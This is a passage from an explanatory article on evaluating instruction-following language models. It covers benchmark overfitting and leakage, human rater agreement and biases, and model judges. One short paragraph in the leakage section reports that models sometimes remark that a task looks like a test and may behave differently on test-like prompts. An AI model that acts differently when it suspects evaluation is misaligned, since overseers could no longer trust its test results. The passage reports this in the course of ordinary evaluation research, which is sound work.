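InstructGPT's raters saw little benefit from this kind of training. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples for each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 copy in 79%. Withholding datasets had not put the T0 copy at a disadvantage, because it was trained on T0++, an extended collection that includes most of the withheld datasets.

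On the 119 withheld English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 and InstructGPT scored 52.1, although InstructGPT had 16 times as many parameters. The original T0 scored 32.3, barely more than the 28.5 that a program gets by copying the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. These scores are ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

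The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation than the metric. The public data leaned towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, and Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets rarely contain requests as varied as those of real users. A helpful extra sentence does lower an answer's ROUGE-L score, but when Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the answers of several models were at least as good as the reference answers, the results correlated almost perfectly with ROUGE-L (0.998).

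Each winning model also had the advantage of training on data similar to the test data, even though the test customers or tasks were held out. InstructGPT had trained on other customers' prompts from the same web page, and Tk-Instruct had trained on other tasks written in the same format.

The best evidence that training data determines which model wins comes from *Self-Instruct* (2022), which trained GPT-3 on instructions and answers that GPT-3 itself had generated. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of GPT-3 on 50,000 examples each from T0's data and from Super-NaturalInstructions. They tested all of them on the 119 withheld tasks and on 252 new prompts for everyday uses such as writing emails.

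| Training of GPT-3 | ROUGE-L on withheld research tasks | Human ratings on 252 everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | Mostly unable to respond |
| T0 data | 37.9 | Far behind Self-Instruct |
| Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 | Far behind Self-Instruct |
| Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 5% behind InstructGPT |
| InstructGPT (first version) | 40.8 | Best of these five |

The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions won easily on tasks from that collection but not on everyday requests. The underlying model was the same, so its size and general knowledge cannot explain the reversal. The Super-NaturalInstructions model might be a reasonable choice for sorting thousands of customer complaints into categories, but the results on everyday requests matter more for a chatbot.

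The format of a test's prompts can greatly change its result. GPT-3 without instruction tuning scored 6.8 in *Self-Instruct* but 45.0 in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, which used the same 119 tasks. The earlier test's prompts gave a definition of the task and two worked examples, while those in *Self-Instruct* gave only the definition. Without examples to imitate, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have.

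### Fixed sets of public prompts

Other laboratories could not repeat the InstructGPT test because OpenAI's customers had not agreed to publish their prompts. *Self-Instruct* offered an early set of 252 prompts that anyone could use. Some of the researchers listed areas in which people might use a language model, including social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote requests for each. They then graded the answers themselves, from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid), because some requests needed expertise that ordinary crowdworkers lack. The graders therefore knew what each request was meant to achieve, but they had also developed one of the models they were grading.

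Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, combined these prompts with four other public sets to make 805, which AlpacaEval later used.

| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 |
| Koala | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness test | 129 |
| Vicuna | 80 |

The result is a mixture of requests such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression, suggesting toys for imaginative play and turning a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song. No product received this exact mixture from its users, so the researchers checked it against real use. They selected 200 requests from a public demonstration of Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, and left out any that contained personal details, were unsafe or asked about the chatbot itself.

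They then calculated win rates for 11 systems on both sets, using language models instead of human raters. The win rates matched closely. In a straight-line fit, a system's win rate on the 805 public prompts accounted for 97% of the variation in win rates on the real requests (*r*² = 0.97).

This is good evidence that the public prompts can separate strong systems from weak ones. It is less convincing for systems of similar quality, because the comparison included both GPT-4, which had a 79% win rate on the public prompts, and a basic LLaMA model, which had 11%. With such a wide range, *r*² can be high even if several systems in the middle are in the wrong order. The same simulated raters judged both sets, so a bias such as a preference for long answers would affect both win rates without lowering the correlation. The check was also not fully independent, because Dubois and colleagues had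 used requests from the demonstration to guide their choice of public prompts.

They also point out that the real requests were fairly simple and took only one turn. Neither set covers tasks like spending an hour revising a grant application with a model's help.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check some parts of a request without a rater. For example, it can count whether a response gives five ideas about a career, though it cannot judge whether they are good. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test based on such checks. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions drawn from 25 checkable types, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas or answering entirely in lower case.

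Even these checks need some judgement. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the formatting symbols. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tests eight versions of the answer, with and without formatting symbols, the first line and the last line, and passes the answer if any version complies. This lets an answer pass despite a harmless opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that is over the word limit if deleting a line makes it short enough. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

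The checks are inexpensive and repeatable, but they cover only part of the request. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words, and an answer that names the wrong person still passes if it meets the word limit.

#### Evidence of overfitting

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this skill extended to other instructions. Its test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types.

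The drop in scores does not prove this by itself, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult instructions. Even a model with no special preparation for IFEval would probably be better at avoiding commas than at counting statements and questions. Their training experiments are better evidence. As they added more of IFEval's own instruction types to the training data, IFEval scores rose, but IFBench scores changed much less. They also trained a model on numbers outside the tested range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training covered the tested numbers, which suggests that what it learned did not fully transfer to other numbers.

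Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, made ten versions of each IFEval prompt by rewording it, adding a harmless extra instruction or changing details such as the word limit. A model passes only if it gets all ten right. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and about 78% on this stricter measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop among 46 models was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

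Most of GPT-5's drop may come from having to pass ten times. If it had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and the results were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). It did better than that because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Some versions were also harder than the original, since writing around 450 words requires more precise control of length than writing at least 400. The change in the ranking is harder to explain in these ways. Gemma-3-IT-27B was 17th on IFEval but 7th on the stricter measure, so IFEval scores evidently overstate some models' reliability more than others'.

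Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found in *LIFT* that testing on new types of instruction does not solve the whole problem either. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on IFTrain, a set of checkable instructions that Pyatkin and colleagues had released with IFBench. The two sets share no instruction types. Goldstein and colleagues then tested the model on IFEval, IFBench and two broader tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also check what the answer says.

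| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% |

The losses on the broader tests are small enough to be due to chance, but the 16-point gain on IFBench clearly did not carry over to them. The model had become better at satisfying checkable instructions, including unfamiliar ones, but not at following instructions in general. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to about 28, and some contained little more than the words the program checked for.

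Goldstein and colleagues propose their own test, in which the model writes a document from an outline and each instruction applies to one section. Programs check the format, and a model judge checks the content. GPT-5.5 ranked first of nine models on these tasks, with a score of 0.96. On tasks where every instruction applied to the whole document, it fell to fifth with 0.71, the same score as the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The whole-document scores may be somewhat too low, because the process that generates the tasks doesn't check whether their instructions contradict each other. Even so, a model's ability to follow instructions evidently depends on how much text each instruction covers.

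### Leakage into training data

Withholding test material only works if it stays out of training. Test items leak when they get into the training data, which is hard to prevent for public tests because researchers put their prompts and reference answers online for others to use, and developers collect pretraining text from the internet. A company that trains on its customers' requests will also pick up test prompts from researchers who are evaluating its models. *Self-Instruct* leaves OpenAI's newer models out of the Super-NaturalInstructions comparison because OpenAI had trained them on recent user data that probably included the test.

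Suppose a model would answer 60% of a test correctly, but 20% of the items have leaked and it has memorised the answers to all of those. Its expected score is then

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 68\%.$$

The extra eight points could easily rank it above a better model. Open-ended prompts have no single answer to memorise, but a model may still have trained on good answers published for the same prompts.

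When the training data is available, researchers can search it for test items, as Sanh and colleagues did for T0. Such a search is useful because many websites list trivia questions with answers, so ordinary pretraining may include direct practice at a task that the researchers believe they have withheld. Outsiders cannot make this check for most commercial models. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether InstructGPT's training data overlapped with their test. If it did, InstructGPT's true disadvantage on those tasks was larger than measured.

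Developers can also train a model for a test without using any of the test's prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues note that the report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes training data made by combining new requests with IFEval's types of instruction. A search of that data for copied prompts would find none, even though the model was trained on the skill IFEval measures.

The most reliable protection is to use prompts that did not exist, or that nobody had published, when the developer trained the model. IFBench combines new instructions with user requests from a part of the WildChat collection that had not been released. Publishing the test weakened that protection. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new prompts from its visitors, but nobody can rerun last year's votes on a new model. Evaluators can also keep a set private, but then outsiders have to trust them about what it contains.

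A prompt that has never leaked may still be recognisable as a test. Language models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it looks like one. If they behave differently on prompts that look like tests, good results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

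## How far human raters agree and where they go wrong

Held-out raters can reveal that a model has learned one group's quirks, but only if they judge the answers well themselves. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters, freelancers working through the data-labelling company Scale AI, often chose differently from the researchers. The raters picked the best of four texts, and two of the researchers later did the same task on a sample of 100 items. The table shows how often two people picked the same text.

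| Pair of people | Cheerful story continuations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The raters did better than chance but were far less consistent than the researchers. On the summaries, they agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. That gap could be due to chance, but their judgments of the trained models also suggest a shared standard. They preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the model mostly copied sentences from the source. They preferred an exact copy of the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

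Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge whether a summary was accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model. But a copied sentence can be true and still miss the point of the post. The instructions also told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

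Scale's quality control did not catch the problem. The company mixed in test items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A freelancer who took the same shortcut as the trusted raters would have passed. Verdicts also went into training almost immediately, so a poor rater's choices could have influenced the model before anyone noticed.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters whose judgments had trained it. A high win rate would show that the model had learned to produce what these raters preferred, but not that they preferred the right thing. New raters from the same company might well have taken the same shortcut.

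### Training raters and watching for drift

Stiennon and colleagues changed the process the following year. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early recruits and then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

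For each comparison, raters read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they understood from them. This order makes ambiguity easier to spot, because someone who has just read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. The raters then rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to work out how confident each rater had to be before the researchers could expect to agree with that rater's verdict 80% of the time.

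Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool. This let the researchers measure agreement and show raters the cases on which they differed. The researchers also paid raters by the hour, so raters had less to gain from shortcuts.

Raters' standards can drift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, the researchers included pairs in most batches that compared a summary from the supervised model with a human-written reference. A change in how often raters preferred the reference would have suggested drift, although a better supervised model could have had the same effect, since the researchers trained several versions during the project. That rate stayed roughly constant. This check would not reveal a mistake that raters had been making from the start.

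On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, where the researchers had the most data, raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. Raters could hardly have matched the researchers more closely, given how often the researchers disagreed among themselves. But the project had trained raters to agree with the researchers and kept those who did, so the result shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, not that the standard was good.

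Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same feedback-trained model, and about 80% when a supervised model's summary was compared with a reference summary. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one person had overlooked, although people who discuss a choice can also persuade each other to agree.

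### Agreement in later projects

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether people applying to be raters for InstructGPT flagged the same sensitive texts as the researchers, ranked answers similarly and wrote good replies to delicate requests. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Applicants also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

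The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% for the held-out raters, who had not taken it. Screening was evidently not necessary for high agreement. Its main purpose was to find people who notice harmful content, which an agreement rate does not measure, since two raters who both overlook an insult still agree. Only one rater judged most of InstructGPT's training comparisons, so any disagreement about them went unrecorded.

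*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their own conversations with the model. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and led interesting discussions would also be good judges. They did not filter for agreement, which averaged about 63% when they later measured it, a level they called poor.

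For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the researchers had agreed. They kept the 16 who matched the researchers more than 70% of the time. On a test this short, a rater whose long-run agreement was 65% would still pass by luck about three times in ten, by getting at least 18 out of 25. In the main project, a single rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time.

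Choosing from four texts makes lucky matches less likely than choosing from two, so the raw percentages are not directly comparable. The usual correction has the form of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is how often two people actually agreed, and *p_e* is how often they would have agreed if both had guessed. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The table assumes that people who guess pick each option equally often and never declare a tie.

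| People compared | Observed | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researcher and rater (Reddit) | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers (Reddit) | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researcher and rater | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two training raters | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
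| Ouyang and colleagues: two held-out raters | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Dubois and colleagues: rater and majority of three others | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 (0.46) as in 2019 (0.48), but their agreement with raters rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on summaries of the same kind of post. This is good evidence that training and close contact with raters improve agreement, although the models and the number of options also changed. Comparisons between the other projects are less informative, because people agree less often when the answers are similar in quality. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged conversations, which may be a harder task and may partly explain their lower figure.

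#### What a majority vote adds

When Stiennon and colleagues combined three raters' verdicts on the same pair, the majority agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. A simple calculation helps to interpret this gain. Suppose everybody, researchers included, picks the better summary with probability *p* and makes mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

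$$P(\text{agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 72% then implies that *p* is about 0.83. A majority of three would be right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 0.92, and would agree with a fourth person about 78% of the time, close to the 77% in the data.

Suppose instead that 44% of the pairs have an obvious winner and people choose at random on the rest. Two people would again agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would do no better than one rater. The actual gain therefore suggests that much of the disagreement about these summaries came from individual mistakes, which more raters can correct. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one judgment per pair, preferring to cover more pairs.

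They also tried to clean the training data by removing raters with low agreement, which did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence verdicts were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse.

### Mistakes, unclear requests and differences in taste

Raters would still disagree about some comparisons however carefully they read. One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples is a post by a woman whose mother left when she was 14 and who is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She worries that she will cry and offend her, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but says she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence, leaving out most of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary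 and three chose the accurate one. They may all have noticed the same faults and disagreed about which was worse.

Open-ended requests leave even more room for such differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of human judgments, mostly on requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores.

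A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

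The researchers then looked for causes in samples of diverging pairs. The table shows the most common causes. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
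| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person, and neither length is wrong. Another user told the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer described the program's strengths, while the other showed the prompt where a user would type commands. The request can be read either way, and only the user knows which they meant.

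Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' individual preferences, and that errors explain a minority of cases. The exact shares are less certain, because when three of the researchers separately classified the same pairs, they agreed on the causes with a kappa of only about 0.59. Reading two answers can also show that one is longer, but it cannot prove that length caused the disagreement. A firmer test would be to have the same raters judge the pairs again some weeks later. Raters who had made careless mistakes would often change their verdicts, but those with a settled preference for short answers would not.

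Whether more raters will help depends on why the raters disagree. If one of them misread an answer, a majority vote will probably correct the mistake. If the request is unclear, more raters will give a better estimate of which reading most people find natural, but the evaluator might do better to ask the user what they meant.

When raters differ in taste, a majority vote can look more decisive than it should. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer about the necklaces. A single rater chosen at random will prefer it 60% of the time, the majority of a random panel of 11 about 75% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is very reliable, but 40% of people still prefer the short answer. Reporting the split would show this.

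Data cleaning can also remove disagreement between raters. The makers of HelpSteer2 excluded items with high disagreement, leaving about 10,000 of the original 12,000 pairs in the public version. Zhang and colleagues restored those items for their study. They found that reward models trained on these verdicts favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

Asking narrower questions can reduce disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement apparently came from how people weighed helpfulness against safety, which someone still has to decide when the questions are separate.

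Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two raters may disagree about which problem is most serious, but each can usually confirm that the other has found a real one.

### Who the raters were

If raters' taste and values affect their verdicts, it matters who the raters are. OpenAI surveyed the raters on its two early projects, and about 20 people responded each time.

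| Survey | Summarisation raters | InstructGPT raters |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 |
| Largest nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| University degree | About 85% | About 89% |
| Age | 67% under 40, nobody over 59 | 74% under 35, nobody over 64 |

The figures from these surveys are rough, because each person accounts for about five percentage points and participation was voluntary, but they show that the raters were younger and much more educated than the general population. Few or none of them resembled a retired user without a degree, or most users who do not speak English. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not know.

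OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so its screening test relied on applicants' own assessment of which groups' sensitive topics they could judge. The researchers also kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with everyone, which made raters more consistent but limited how many kinds of people could take part.

Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their raters' preferences should stand for everyone's, and they suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the verdicts of raters from that group might deserve more weight. Weighting verdicts this way would require several raters for each answer and some information about who they are. InstructGPT's data could not support it because most comparisons had only one rater and the survey of raters was anonymous.

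### Length, tone and expectations

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong, if the same irrelevant feature sways all of them. Length is the best-documented example. To estimate its effect, Stiennon and colleagues added a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Arena later did:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma\log(L_i/L_j))}}$$

The θ values describe the two sources of summaries, *L* is a summary's length and γ measures how much raters favour longer ones. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of what raters would have preferred at the same length. This adjustment lowered the feedback-trained model's win rate against the human-written references by about 5 percentage points.

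Length mattered more for the news articles, where raters had given higher marks to an article's first three sentences, copied verbatim, than to the references. The copied sentences were about 50% longer. A similar calculation, which estimated their mark at the references' length, reduced their lead from 0.69 to 0.14 points, so length accounted for about four-fifths of it.

Not all of this effect is bias, because raters were told to reward summaries that covered the important points. The same applies to the crowdworkers in Dubois and colleagues' study, who preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. Isolating the bias would require pairs of answers with the same content, such as an answer and a padded version of it.

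Even so, length can distort a comparison between models. Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In their human evaluation, ChatGPT had a win rate of 52.9% against a common baseline, while a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, had 55.1%. The difference is within the margin of error, but even a tie with so small a model would be surprising. The researchers think the length limit probably explains the result.

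Tone is harder to measure than length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that differed in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors raters perceived, even though their task was to identify errors. If a firm tone makes false statements harder to spot, asking raters about accuracy will not fully solve the problem. Overall preference scores covered many types of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual ones. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. Even careful raters can miss errors they lack the knowledge to check, whatever the tone.

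#### Ratings that follow the advertisement

What people have heard about a model can also affect their opinion of it. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people in the United States each used one of six GPT and Claude models. They first read a description of their model, but two-thirds of them were given the description of a stronger or weaker model. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

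Before starting the three tasks, participants who had read an overly flattering description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those whose model had been undersold. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The oversold group gave higher ratings even though their models were weaker on average, since the best model in a family could not be oversold.

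The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect. But quality did not predict how people's opinions of the model changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change much better (0.47 and 0.50).

Morabito and colleagues infer that user ratings measure "expectation management" at least as much as the model itself. Their evidence for this inference is weaker than their evidence for the effect of the description. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. With such a noisy measure, the study could easily have missed a real link between the quality of the work and users' opinions.

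The experiment also differs from most evaluations of instruction-following models in that participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, and rated it after a long session. Chatbot Arena's visitors compare two unnamed models, so a model's reputation can influence their votes only if they recognise it from its style or ask it what it is. The result is more relevant to customer surveys and rating buttons in named products.

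### Raters who may be using AI

Since 2023, evaluators have also had to consider whether a paid rater made the judgment at all. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models when producing text. The estimate does not cover how many use them to compare answers, which is harder to detect because a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no text to inspect.

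It could seriously distort a comparison between people and model judges. Suppose people who make their own choices agree with a certain judge 65% of the time, but 35% of the "human" verdicts come from that same judge. The measured agreement would be

$$0.35\times100\%+0.65\times65\%\approx77\%.$$

If raters used a chatbot to make their choices, the model judge would appear to match people far better than it does. Raters who used the same chatbot would also agree with each other unusually often, so a quality check based on agreement would favour them. Dubois and colleagues dropped one crowdworker partway through AlpacaFarm because that person agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, much less than the other raters did. This was a reasonable way to find someone who was guessing, but a rater who copied GPT-4's choices would have passed easily.

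Researchers now try to prevent raters from using AI to do the task. Morabito and colleagues put a button on each page that people could not see but an automated browser might press, and hid words in the page that would turn up in a conversation if software had read them. They also included attention checks, reviewed every submission by hand and replaced ten participants. These measures work best against automated programs and are less likely to catch a person who reads the task and asks a chatbot on their phone.

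*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how 165 crowdworkers in the United States performed under similar precautions. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. Each person sorted 20 texts into categories from a published study, a more clearly defined task than choosing the better of two answers. The crowdworkers agreed with the human coders less often than the coders agreed with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Language models agreed with the coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other. An untrained crowdworker who secretly used a model might therefore have looked like a better rater without providing an independent human judgment.

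## How a language model judges answers, and its known biases

Reward models were scoring answers in place of raters several years before researchers began asking chatbots for verdicts. Developers mainly use the scores in training, but the same scores can also compare finished answers. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from the supervised summariser by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, *r*. For each pair of summaries that a rater had compared, training adjusted the model to reduce the loss

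$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 if both summaries get the same score, 0.13 if the preferred one is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. The researchers set the scale so that the human-written references score 0 on average.

The larger reward model matched raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two raters matched each other (66.9%), even though its training comparisons covered only Reddit posts. It was also sensitive to changes in meaning that barely altered the wording. In 97.2% of cases, it scored the original summary higher than a version that swapped the roles of the people in the story.

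Raters somewhat prefer longer summaries, and the reward model had a stronger bias in the same direction. The researchers asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest edits they could. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

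A reward model also applies one fixed standard, learned from its training comparisons. An evaluator who wants to know which answer would suit a ten-year-old has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model. With a general chat model, the evaluator can write the new standard into the prompt.

### The steps of a judging run

A widely used procedure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It works as follows.

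1. A program fills in a template with the user's request and two answers, which it labels Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge does not see which models wrote them.
2. The template tells the judge to choose the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, and tells the judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names.
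3. The judge writes a short comparison and then a letter in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. The program reads only the letter.
4. The program repeats the run with the answers in the opposite order. An answer wins if the judge prefers it both times. If the two runs disagree, the program records a tie.

Suppose one answer to the career request proposes practical changes and the other offers questions to think over. If the judge picks the answer with practical changes in both runs, that answer wins. If it picks whichever answer came first in each run, neither answer wins.

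The details of this procedure vary between studies and affect the win rate. Some evaluators let a clear verdict in one run override a tie in the other. Others average the probabilities that the judge assigns to each letter in the two runs, which keeps information about how close each judgment was. An answer with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other then scores 0.65, whereas it would be a tie under the rule above.

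When a model judge receives the turns of a conversation in separate prompts, it can confuse one assistant's earlier answer with the other's. In one MT-Bench conversation, the user asked for a plan based on the assistant's second example. One assistant correctly developed its own second example, about a Dalí painting. GPT-4, judging the turns in separate prompts, mistakenly used the other assistant's second example, the *Mona Lisa*, and marked the correct answer down. Showing the judge both conversations in full made such mistakes much rarer.

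Zheng and colleagues count the written comparison as an advantage because it lets people see why the judge chose an answer, but one of their own examples is a reason for caution. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the first because it was "more detailed". When the answers were shown in the opposite order, it chose the other one and called that "more detailed". Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other.

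### Marks, rubrics, trained judges and panels

Comparing every pair of models takes many more runs as the number of models grows. Ten models make 45 pairs, so judging each pair on 80 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, takes 7,200 runs. If the judge instead scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, it takes 800 runs. However, scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge changes. In a third method, reference-guided grading, the judge's prompt also includes a reference answer, which is mainly useful for subjects such as mathematics.

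Rubrics had become popular by 2026. A rubric is a list of yes/no criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. A rubric for the career request might ask whether there are exactly five ideas and whether any of them costs nothing to try. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes a large example, HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. The criteria carry different weights, and an answer loses points for meeting a negative one. Because the judge sees one answer at a time, the order of answers cannot matter, and nobody has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. But an answer gets no credit for strengths the rubric's writers did not think of.

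Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Before this training, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies, depending on the prompt, lacked a verdict in the required format, and at most 16.2% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. The researchers then trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to choose directly between A, B and a tie. The format errors disappeared, and 65.0% of its verdicts stayed the same after a swap, matching GPT-4. Such a judge is similar to a reward model, except that it reads both answers together.

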